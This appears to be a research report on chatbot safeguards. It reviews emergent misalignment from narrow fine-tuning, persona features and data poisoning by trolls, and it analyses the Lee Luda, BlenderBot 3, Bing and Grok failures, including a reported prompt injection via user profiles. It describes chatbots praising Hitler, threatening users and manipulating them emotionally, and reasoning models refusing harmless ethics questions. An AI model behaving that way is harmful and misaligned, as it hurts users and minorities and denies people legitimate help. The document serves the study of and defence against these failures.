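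Roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers in the original experiment were hostile or otherwise misaligned, and the rate rose to about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). The 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

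Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using over a million responses. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can also become misaligned, depending on the training material. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data, but never after training on insecure code.

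### Evidence for a toxic persona inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal numbers down into many features that each tend to become active on a recognisable kind of text. They compared how active the features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, then tested the ones that had become more active.

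In ordinary training text, the feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the toxic persona. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was also strongly active on attacks that ask a model to play a character, which suggests that prompts and fine-tuning can affect the same part of the model.

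Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pre-training, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because such characters typically give bad advice. The model then shows the character's other behaviour too. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four open models and traced them to web documents. Many of these were stories about villains and domination, so removing the source of the problem would mean deleting a lot of fiction.

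### Early warnings and incomplete repairs

The toxic-persona feature can reveal a problem before the model's answers do. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the feature became more active once 5% of the examples were bad. The model's answers to the usual test questions showed no misalignment until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Developers can also stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned the programming task before they became misaligned. Stopping at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of what the model would have learned, though in one case only 75%.

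A little more training seems to reverse misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training GPT-4o on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Good health advice worked almost as well, even though the misalignment came from training on code.

Dubiński and colleagues show that such repairs can be incomplete. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The rate was about ten times higher when the prompt resembled the programming tasks, though still only 0.41%. Mixing the good and bad examples was much less effective. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt resembled the programming tasks.

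They also tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't adopt it as its normal character. The trained GPT-4.1 behaved much better with no system prompt, but became misaligned under several innocent prompts, especially one telling it not to worry about offending people, much like the instruction xAI gave Grok in July 2025. The same prompts did not misalign the original GPT-4.1, so a prompt that is safe with one version of a model may be unsafe with the next.

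*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also makes models less safe, though not as much as fine-tuning on harmful data. On toxic prompts, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* found an average toxicity score of 18% for ordinary chatbots and 42% for similar models fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. A system prompt that prohibited toxic language lowered the ordinary chatbots' score to 13%, but the reasoning models' score only to 41%. The reasoning models also refused 83% of simple, harmless questions about ethics, up from under 1%.

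### A release check for later changes

The following check combines the findings so far. It is not a published standard, and researchers have not tested it as a whole. It applies to any change in what the chatbot reads or how it computes its replies, including changes that seem unrelated to safety.

| Change | Reason to test | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or persona | Harmless personas made ChatGPT refuse less often | Friendly and hostile messages, requests for opinions about social groups, and insulting statements the chatbot might agree with, all under the exact new prompt |
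| Retrieved content, such as search results or posts | Sparrow found web pages that supported stereotypes | The same questions with harmless, biased and hostile documents |
| Weights | Narrow or even harmless fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour | All earlier tests, including long conversations, plus open questions on unrelated subjects and prompts that resemble the new training data, under every system prompt in use |
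| Guard model, its policy or its cut-off | Small changes to the instructions can shift errors from misses to false alarms | Known unsafe replies, ordinary messages, and harmless mentions of minorities |

The developer should run the old and new versions on the same messages and score both with the same fixed version of a classifier. People should then check the replies it flags and a sample of those it passes. Each test should measure both the share of toxic replies and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. Running the chatbot with its guard model switched off also helps, since a good guard model can hide that the chatbot itself has become worse.

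Small differences between versions may be due to chance. Suppose each version answers 3,000 messages, and the old one gives 3 toxic replies and the new one 6. If both were equally safe, the new version would still give at least 6 of the 9 toxic replies about 25% of the time. If the new version gave 12 toxic replies instead of 6, the corresponding chance would be under 2%, which would be good evidence that it is worse.

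Detecting changes in rare failures requires very large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 23,500 messages per version. For a rise from 5% to 10%, about 430 per version are enough. Hostile messages produce more failures, so testing with them is the quickest way to tell whether a safeguard has weakened. Ordinary messages are still needed to measure over-blocking.

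The developer should set the limits before seeing the results. A clear rise in toxic replies or wrongly blocked messages should stop the release. So should a single confirmed case of the chatbot praising Nazis in answer to a harmless question, because it may be a sign of a broader change in the model.

If the new version passes, the developer can release it to a small share of users first and have people judge a random sample of conversations. User reports are not enough, since BlenderBot 3's users reported only a small fraction of its inappropriate replies. If the new version exceeds the same limits during this trial, the developer should restore the old one without waiting to find the cause. To do this, the developer needs to have saved the old weights, system prompt, guard policy and retrieval settings together, because restoring the old prompt alone could create a combination that nobody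 has tested.

After restoring the old version, the developer can reverse the changes one at a time in a test system to find the one responsible. If the cause is the prompt, the method in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* can help identify which parts lead to toxic replies.

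## Public failures from Lee Luda to Grok and the safeguards in place

Developers rarely publish their release tests, so outsiders learn much of what they know about safeguards in real products from failures. Scatter Lab's Lee Luda, Meta's BlenderBot 3, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and xAI's Grok all drew wide criticism for offensive replies between 2021 and 2025. All four developers said they had taken precautions, but only Meta released enough data for others to check how well they worked. The evidence on the other three is mostly company statements and screenshots, which show the worst replies but not how common they were.

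### Lee Luda, January 2021

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on 23 December 2020, according to Pulse News' *Korea's controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021). Luda played a 20-year-old student on Facebook Messenger. The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) reported that it attracted more than 750,000 users in 20 days.

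Luda learned its informal style from private messages. Scatter Lab also ran Science of Love, an app whose users uploaded their chats from the messaging service KakaoTalk and paid for an estimate of how much affection they showed. The company confirmed that it had trained Luda on these chats, as Bu reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*. The data included 10 billion conversations, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*.

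The safeguards Scatter Lab described were mainly keyword filters. During the beta test, the company immediately added a filter whenever it found a discriminatory term or a hateful expression aimed at a group, according to the statement quoted in Asia Economy's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Luda also had a list of banned sexual words. Users got around it with euphemisms and shared them on internet forums, according to a complaint that Asia Economy quoted.

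Users did not need such tricks to get hateful replies. They asked Luda what it thought of lesbians, Black people, disabled people or the subway seats reserved for pregnant women, and it answered with disgust or contempt. The replies Bu quotes consist largely of everyday words that would be harmless in an answer about spoiled food. A keyword filter can't ban those words without making the chatbot nearly useless. A classifier that evaluated the question and reply together would have had a better chance of catching the hateful replies.

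Users also said Luda had revealed real names and detailed addresses, although Scatter Lab maintained that it had removed such information from the training data. South Korea's privacy regulator opened an investigation, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and later fined the company. Scatter Lab suspended Luda on 11 January 2021, after 20 days. Because the two controversies overlapped, we can't tell whether the hateful replies alone would have led to the suspension.

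Three days earlier, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, had said the company fully expected people to treat an AI in socially unacceptable ways. Kim referred to Tay and acknowledged that keywords could not block every inappropriate conversation, but said Luda would receive training signals about which language was bad. In a statement quoted by VICE World News, the company later called Luda "a childlike AI who has just started talking with people". The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) likewise describes users as having taught the chatbot hate speech.

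The model that gave the offensive answers was probably still the one that Scatter Lab had released. On 8 January, Kim was preparing the new training and expected the first results to reach Luda later that quarter. The comparison with a child is therefore misleading if it suggests that Luda picked up its prejudices from users after the launch, although a hostile user could still influence a reply through the conversation itself.

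Some people blamed the lack of testing. A user who had joined a beta test the previous July told VICE World News the outcome was "predictable". Lee Jae-woong, founder of the internet company Daum, said Scatter Lab should suspend Luda until it passed minimum tests for discrimination and hate. Even a short list of direct questions about minorities would probably have exposed the problem, since ordinary users found it that way.

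Scatter Lab brought Luda back in October 2022. Asia Economy reports that the company had added a model to detect abuse and a system of penalties, following an ethics checklist drawn up with a government ministry and two public bodies. Penalties may discourage people from harassing the chatbot, but they don't prevent prejudiced answers to polite questions.

### BlenderBot 3, August 2022

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 with much more protection. The chatbot used a safety classifier and a keyword list, and Shuster and colleagues also trained it on conversations in which someone responds well after being told that a remark was offensive. Only adults in the United States could use the public demo, and they had to accept that the chatbot might make offensive statements and agree not to provoke such statements on purpose.

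Before the release, Shuster and colleagues tested the model without its filters. On polite messages, at least one of three detection tools flagged 1.1% of its replies, compared with 2.8% for the first BlenderBot, but on hostile dialogues the figures were 27.8% and 16.1%. When the researchers sent it hateful statements about social groups, a safety classifier flagged 42.6% of its replies as offensive, compared with 6.5% for the first BlenderBot.

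Shuster and colleagues describe the unfiltered model as largely safer than its predecessors. This is fair for its replies to ordinary messages, but the results on hateful statements are a serious exception. Meta therefore depended most on its filters in conversations that hostile users were likely to start.

*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that within days of its launch, Meta's chatbot was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and expressing doubt about whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Meta kept the demo online. Joelle Pineau, its head of fundamental AI research, wrote on 8 August that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that public demos were important for building robust systems. She also pointed to the warning Meta had given at launch (Fortune, 2022).

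In a note that Meta added to Shuster and colleagues' launch announcement, Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate, or about 290. Crowd workers later found a rate of 1.1%, which would make the number about 2,900, so Meta's first public figure was probably too low by a factor of ten.

Without blaming anyone in particular, Meta argued in its announcement that all conversational AI sometimes imitates offensive language, that researchers cannot simulate every situation in a lab, and that some people use chatbots with bad intentions. Peter Lee had made much the same argument after Tay. Meta's case was stronger because it had presented BlenderBot 3 as a research project and released the conversations so that others could study the failures.

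Those conversations show how much a chatbot's audience can change once it is in the news. Xu and colleagues compared users Meta had attracted with a small advertising campaign before the release with those who came afterwards. The early users started far fewer hostile conversations and set off the safety classifier less often. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook, or Meta and its chief executive. The quiet trial had produced about 24,000 replies, but Meta had learned little from it about the conversations it would face in its first week of publicity.

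Users also sent inappropriate messages more often than the chatbot did. Crowd workers judged 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, and 23% in the conversations where the filter was triggered most often, nearly ten times the chatbot's rate in each case. Many users evidently misbehaved despite being asked to promise good behaviour.

### Learning from helpful users and ignoring trolls

Meta planned to train later versions on what users said and on which replies they liked. Trolls could therefore teach the next version bad behavior, a risk that many people associate with Tay. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a companion study by the same group (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), tested ways to find and remove the trolls' contributions before training.

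Ju and colleagues divided messages from Build it Break it Fix it among imaginary users, giving each user about ten to label as safe or unsafe. Helpers always gave the right label, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong one 80% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 of these messages and measured its error on 1,000 correctly labelled ones, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally, so guessing would produce an error of 50%.

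The simplest defence checks each message separately. The program divides the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. If the predicted label differs from the user's label, the program removes the message. Another defence removes all messages from users whose labels differ from the model's predictions too often. A combined version removes the worst users first, then the remaining suspicious messages.

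A fourth method gives each message a trust score. Let f(x) be the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose for message x, and let g(x) be the average of f over the same user's other messages. Then

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(x)

where α sets how much the message counts compared with the user's record. Suppose a troll labels a disguised insult as safe, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. Judged alone, the message passes a cut-off of 0.5. If the troll's other labels average 0.2 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.4 and the program removes the message.

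The table shows the classifier's error. In the last column, half the users are what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only disguised offensive messages and always label them safe.

| Defence | No trolls | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Check each message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
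| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove every wrong label (ideal case) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record works well against ordinary trolls, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. The best method still removed a lot of good data, since only 54% of the messages it discarded were mislabelled.

Against gaslight trolls, every defence that removed or relabelled data made the classifier worse than doing nothing. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled disguised insults for the model to learn from. They consider such trolls realistic, and real attackers may well resemble them, because people who want to corrupt a chatbot have good reason to avoid obvious insults.

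In another test, on 527 messages that real users had sent to BlenderBot 3, the trust score picked out poor messages better than checking each one separately did. This supports the general idea, but the messages came from only 81 conversations.

These methods protect only the next version of a chatbot. Meta trained BlenderBot 3 in large batches and did not update it during conversations, so trolls can't have retrained it in the few days before the antisemitic replies appeared. Those replies came from the released model, the web pages it had searched or the conversation itself, and the filters did not block them.

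### Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, almost seven years after Tay. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and could search the web. In the launch announcement, Microsoft said it had added safeguards against harmful content and that its teams were working on content blocking and on preventing discriminatory material.

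Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. In a roughly two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Little of this contained slurs, so a classifier trained mainly on hate speech might have missed much of it.

Roose also saw one of the safeguards at work when the chatbot described destructive acts it might commit and a generic error message then replaced the text. The filter had apparently flagged the reply as unsafe, but only after Roose had read it. A program that displays each word as the model produces it has to check the text as it goes, or users will see what the filter later removes.

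Microsoft kept the chatbot online. On 15 February, it said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it into replies that did not fit the intended tone, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. It began to relax the limits the following week.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Roose's conversation may have been hard to predict, but the general risk was known. Tests at Meta and DeepMind had already shown that chatbots become easier to provoke as a conversation goes on. Testing long conversations before the launch could have revealed the weakness.

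Microsoft never said how many of Bing's replies were offensive. Xu and colleagues mention that Bing and ChatGPT misbehaved after BlenderBot 3 came out, and point out that academic researchers have no access to data from such commercial chatbots. Microsoft's limit of five questions per session was crude, but the company could introduce it in a day without retraining the model.

### Grok, July 2025

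Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok publicly answers people who mention its account. Two months before the July failure, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

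These promises are the best available description of Grok's safeguards in July. They cover who may change the instructions and who watches the results, but not whether a classifier checks replies before Grok posts them.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok significantly |
| 6 July | xAI adds a line to the published prompt saying that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
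| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | According to xAI, a code update brings old instructions back into use |
| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler and posts other antisemitic material. xAI stops its text replies in the afternoon, begins deleting posts and removes the line added on 6 July |
| 9 July | Musk says that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" |
| 12 July | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

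In its posts of 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, made an antisemitic claim about people with Jewish surnames, and called itself by a nickname based on Hitler's name. It also insulted politicians in Turkey and Poland. That day, xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts and had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. This suggests that xAI previously had no such check, or one that was too weak.

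### What xAI and Musk said had happened

xAI's apology traced the failure to an update of the code that prepares the input for the Grok account on X. The update was active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was online. During that time, old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views. xAI said that this was independent of the underlying language model.

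xAI tested Grok's instructions one by one and identified three it considered responsible. The first was to be blunt and not fear offending people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement before its values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

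The claim that the failure was independent of the model is true only in the sense that xAI had apparently not changed the model's weights that night. The model still wrote the posts. An instruction to match somebody's tone does not require praise for Hitler, and another model might have refused. Researchers would have to test the same instructions on several models to show how much of the fault lay with Grok's training.

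Musk put more weight on the model and its users, writing that Grok had been too eager to please and to be manipulated. Both explanations can be true, since instructions to mirror users would make any model more compliant. Deleting the old instructions would be enough if they were the whole problem, but if Grok is easy to manipulate in general, xAI would also have to change its training or check its replies.

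Neither account fits all the evidence. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok made antisemitic remarks when nobody had posted anything bigoted earlier in the thread, and several users objected without success. On 6 July, more than a day before the update that xAI blamed, TechCrunch reported that Grok was repeating claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood.

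Many outside observers instead pointed to the line about politically incorrect claims, which anyone could read on GitHub. xAI removed that line on 8 July, which suggests that the company also suspected it at first, but the apology did not name it as a cause. The timing fits this explanation, and the wording is close to an instruction that made a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 misbehave in later research. The evidence is still circumstantial, because xAI changed several things within a few days and outsiders could not test them separately.

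Publishing the prompt helped people notice a risky change, but it did not show Grok's full input. According to xAI, the update added further instructions to that input. To let outsiders check a chatbot, a developer would need to publish the model's complete input, including any text that other parts of the system add.

xAI has not disclosed how many offensive posts Grok made or what tests the update went through. It has not said whether a classifier examined the posts, or why the monitoring team needed most of a day to stop them. It has also not released the experiments that singled out the three instructions. Without these, nobody outside the company can tell whether a safeguard failed or was missing.

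### How toxic Grok's ordinary replies are

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of Grok's public behaviour. It covers 182,707 conversations on X from March to early October 2025, the months around the failure, with nearly 1.1 million posts by users and Grok. The researchers scored Grok's replies with Detoxify and read every reply it flagged.

Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, which implies a total of about 407,000 replies. It classified 150 of the flagged replies as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. It found no threats or attacks on people's identity.

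The absence of identity attacks is surprising because the dataset includes 8 July. One reason may be that xAI had deleted the posts. Migliarini and colleagues warn that moderators may have removed the worst failures before the collection, and they call their rate a conservative lower bound. They also collected only about 150 conversations for every six hours in July, so the 16-hour failure would account for only about 400 of the 182,707 conversations. Detoxify may also have missed some coded antisemitism.

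The 0.09% is therefore a rough estimate for ordinary days and is almost no use for understanding the failure. Even for ordinary days, it has errors in both directions. Detoxify tends to flag swearing whatever its purpose. In one example, a user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy for flood victims in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. The result was full of profanity but attacked nobody.

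Migliarini and colleagues found two common causes. Some users asked Grok to play a character, and it prioritized that request over its usual restraint. In other cases, Grok copied the style of users who swore or were hostile. One user abused Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok gave a correct scientific explanation in similarly coarse language.

This copying resembles the behaviour that xAI blamed on its old instructions, but it was probably not limited to those 16 hours. One of the published insults dates from March 2025, almost four months earlier. The overall rate doesn't show whether the copying became less common after July.

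A toxic reply on X also reaches more people than one in a private chat. In the sampled threads, Grok's replies averaged 39 likes, compared with 55 for people's replies. Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments over topics like elections, wars and vaccines, so many of its replies appeared where people were already angry.

### The reports of August 2026

In August 2026, Grok reportedly repeated abusive text from users' profiles. It falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and called for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). IBTimes UK had first reported the exploit three days earlier, on 15 August.

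Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat only as information. If Grok receives a user's profile along with the question, a command in the profile can work like one in the message. This resembles Tay's "repeat after me", except that other readers may not see the command in the thread.

The evidence for this episode is much weaker than for the one in July 2025. It comes from a single outlet, whose reports attribute the explanation to Grok rather than to an investigation by xAI. A chatbot's account of its own failure is unreliable because the model normally can't inspect the code or logs and may repeat what people are saying about it. The exploit is technically plausible, but its cause, duration and number of posts remain unconfirmed.

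Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of articles about Grok's insults dated 19 August 2026, is probably not independent confirmation. It covers a criminal investigation in Ankara, a Polish complaint and the European Commission's response to that complaint, all from July 2025, and does not mention user profiles.

Text from outside the conversation had already caused trouble in 2025. Shortly after the July failure, some users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found posts about the scandal and answered with Hitler's name. xAI acknowledged the problem and changed the prompt. Developers who delete a chatbot's offensive posts therefore also have to consider that it may later find news reports and jokes about them.

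Grok also caused a scandal at the end of 2025, when it edited photographs of people, including children, without their consent to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. In *grok*, Masnick and Bode describe lawsuits against xAI and arrests of users that followed. These images did more direct harm than most offensive text does, but text classifiers and conversation tests were not designed to prevent them.

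### The cases compared

| Case | Safeguards the developer described | What got through | How long it lasted | What the developer blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Keyword filters, extended during a beta test | Contempt for minorities in answer to direct questions | 20 days, then suspended until 2022 | Limits of keywords, expected misuse by users, and an AI that still had much to learn |
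| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Classifier and keyword list on messages and replies, safety training, warnings and terms of use | Antisemitic stereotypes; 1.1% of replies inappropriate according to crowd workers | Never suspended over the replies; Meta studied the first three and a half months | Known faults of conversational AI, situations nobody can simulate, and some ill-intentioned users |
| Bing, 2023 | Content blocking and other measures against harmful material | Insults, threats and emotional manipulation, mostly in long conversations | Ten days until Microsoft limited session length; never withdrawn | Long sessions and the model's tendency to reflect a user's tone |
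| Grok, July 2025 | Published prompts, review of prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring | Praise for Hitler and other antisemitic posts | 16 hours according to xAI, though similar claims appeared on 6 July | xAI: old instructions restored by a code update. Musk: too much compliance with users |
| Grok, August 2026 (weakly documented) | No separate account from xAI | Abusive text copied from user profiles | Unknown | Grok itself: a "prompt-injection glitch" |

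## Why published methods did not prevent the failures

By 2020, researchers had published safeguards that greatly reduced toxic replies in tests, yet most well-known failures came later. The methods may have been too weak against hostile users. Developers may not have used them, or a later change may have bypassed them. Some developers may have wanted fewer restrictions because they disagreed about what counts as toxic. Companies may also have skipped safeguards because no outside body required them. These explanations overlap, and none fits every case.

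### Whether a filter from 2020 would have caught the worst replies

The best safeguard in Meta's 2020 comparison was a filter that checked the chatbot's draft reply together with the conversation. The table estimates what such a filter would have done in each case. These estimates are inferred from descriptions of the replies and published error rates, not from tests.

| Case | Would the filter have caught the worst replies? | Main reason for doubt |
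|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Probably, if they were openly abusive | Captions that were offensive only because of the picture would have got through, and the method did not exist yet |
| Lee Luda, 2021 | Probably most of them, with the user's question as context | Meta's training data was in English and Luda spoke Korean |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | No, because Meta ran a filter of this kind and antisemitic replies still got through | None |
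| Bing, 2023 | Some of the insults and threats, but probably not the declarations of love | Manipulative text can look friendly |
| Grok, July 2025 | Very probably the praise for Hitler, but perhaps not the remarks about surnames | Coded antisemitism, and any posts in languages other than English |
| Grok, August 2026 | Probably the call for an assassination, but not the false accusation | Poor documentation, and a false claim need not be toxic |

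The wording of Grok's posts supports the estimate for July 2025. Czopek (2025) records that Grok named Hitler as the best historical figure to deal with "anti-white hate". When a user asked why, it recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps. A classifier trained on hostile conversations would probably flag these replies. Grok's remark that people with certain surnames "keep popping up" in left-wing activism is harder to catch because its meaning depends on an antisemitic meme. The filter might have flagged the post for the word "Jewish", but it might also flag a harmless sentence about Jewish history.

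Grok posts finished replies on X, so users would hardly notice the delay from a check that takes a fraction of a second. Bing's chatbot was a harder case because it displayed its text while still writing.

Filtering Grok's replies would have had a real drawback, since it would have blocked some harmless ones. Recent guard models block 2% to 3% of harmless replies in ordinary traffic, and the rate for Grok would probably be higher because people often ask it about wars, religion and elections.

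Even a filter that missed half the hateful posts could have shortened Grok's failure by alerting staff. Suppose a chatbot posts 1,000 replies an hour and the filter normally flags 10 of them. If 5% of the replies become hateful and the filter catches half of those, it will flag about 35 an hour. Staff watching the count would notice the jump within an hour or two, whereas Grok's failure lasted 16 hours. These numbers are only an illustration, because xAI has not published Grok's hourly volume.

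### How much hostile users explain

Every filter that researchers have tested lets some unsafe replies through, and attackers can keep trying and share what works. A determined crowd will therefore get a few offensive replies out of any chatbot, even one built by a careful developer.

BlenderBot 3 fits this explanation best, since Meta used its own published methods and many users set out to provoke the chatbot. Bing fits fairly well, because its worst replies came in long conversations and were unlike the hate speech that most classifiers learn from. Lee Luda fits badly, because users could get it to express contempt for minorities just by asking direct questions. The evidence is mixed for Grok in July 2025. Musk blamed manipulation by users, but one widely shared example came from a thread in which nobody had posted anything bigoted.

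Companies with access to similar methods appear to have got very different results in the same period, which suggests that the available methods were not the main limit. In ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok scored 21. Researchers tested the chatbots with survey questions, open-ended requests, conversations with several steps, document summaries and images. They imitated average users, not attackers, so the scores reveal little about how well each chatbot would withstand a coordinated attack.

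The scores are also open to objections, and not only over the disputed category on Zionism. The models did worst on document summaries, where the ADL expected them to point out and rebut hateful arguments, but a person who asks for a summary may want only an accurate one. Some failures are much less debatable. Given a fairly simple request, one model wrote a video script that blamed economic crises on "Jewish-controlled central banks". Scores for the oldest and plainest conspiracy theories would be a fairer way to compare companies than the overall index.

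Weak methods explain more of the failures in languages other than English. In the ADL's later study, every chatbot did worse in Persian than in English. Researchers collected 800 replies from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. When asked whether American behaviour was "Jewlike", a derogatory term in Persian, the models mostly answered as if this were an ordinary question about international relations. The study used only eight prompts, most of them about the war, so it can't establish how large the gap is in general. But all four competitors' chatbots shared the weakness, so carelessness at one company is unlikely to be the cause.

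### Published methods that were not ready to use

Developers can use a published method only if they can afford it, adapt it to their own system and maintain it. Meta described its filter about two months before Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda. To copy it, the start-up would have had to collect and label hostile conversations in Korean. Scatter Lab's reliance on keywords was also common. According to *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, most tools for detecting offensive language in dialogue still looked for keywords in 2021, and they generally checked the user's messages rather than the chatbot's replies. These difficulties explain why Scatter Lab had no good classifier, but not why it launched Luda without asking it a few direct questions about minorities.

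Meta had the method and the staff, but its classifier did poorly on messages from the public until the team retrained it, months after the launch.

xAI had fewer excuses in 2025. Developers could by then download guard models free of charge and write their own rules for them. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to business customers, advises them not to rely on the model alone. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) tells customers to add its content-safety filter and safety instructions, and to run their own evaluations before they put the model into a product.

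Checking a short reply with a guard model would probably also have added little to the computation needed to write it. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), issued under xAI's new trading name, places that model in a "1.5T-scale" family, or roughly 1.5 trillion parameters. A guard model with 8 billion parameters is about 0.5% of that size. Even if the Grok of July 2025 was several times smaller, the guard model would still have been small by comparison.

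xAI's own account of its safeguards suggests that it had no strong filter for hate speech. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published six weeks after the failure, the company lists filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. It names none for hate speech. The list may be incomplete, and the tests in the card cover Grok's website and API, not the account on X. But its announcement of a ban on hate speech on 8 July also suggests that no effective check was running before then.

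xAI also seems to have had very few people working on Grok's safety. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting that the team responsible for preventing serious harm had two or three members for most of 2025. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed Grok's guardrails or never built them. That conclusion rests mainly on the later scandal over sexual images, but the staffing figure also covers July.

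The explanation that developers did not use the published methods therefore fits Grok well and Lee Luda in part. It does not fit BlenderBot 3, or Tay, whose developers could not have used research from 2020. xAI could settle the question for Grok by publishing a log of the checks that ran on its replies on 7 and 8 July, which would show whether a classifier scored the posts as safe, meaning the method was too weak, or whether xAI ran no classifier at all.

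### What a late change can and cannot explain

A safeguard that passes its release test can be removed by a later change. xAI blamed the July failure on a code update that restored old instructions, the third time in five months that it had blamed a change to Grok's instructions for bad behaviour. In February, as Czopek recounts, users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had made the change thinking it would help. In May, an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide". These three incidents are good evidence that xAI did not review changes carefully enough.

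The other chatbots don't fit this pattern. Tay, Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3 seem to have failed in the form their developers released, and there is no sign that a late change caused Bing's behaviour.

Even in Grok's case, the update is only part of the explanation, because bad instructions lead to bad public posts only if neither the model's training nor a separate check stops them. A filter that reads only the conversation and the reply would have kept working through xAI's update, since a new line in the system prompt doesn't affect it. Willison (2025) quotes Ian Bicking, a software developer, who argued that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism by adjusting a system prompt. His argument implies that the real problem was xAI's looser approach to safety, but he overstates the point. Personas in the system prompt made ChatGPT much more toxic in 2023, although that was an older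 model and the researchers had asked it for negative remarks.

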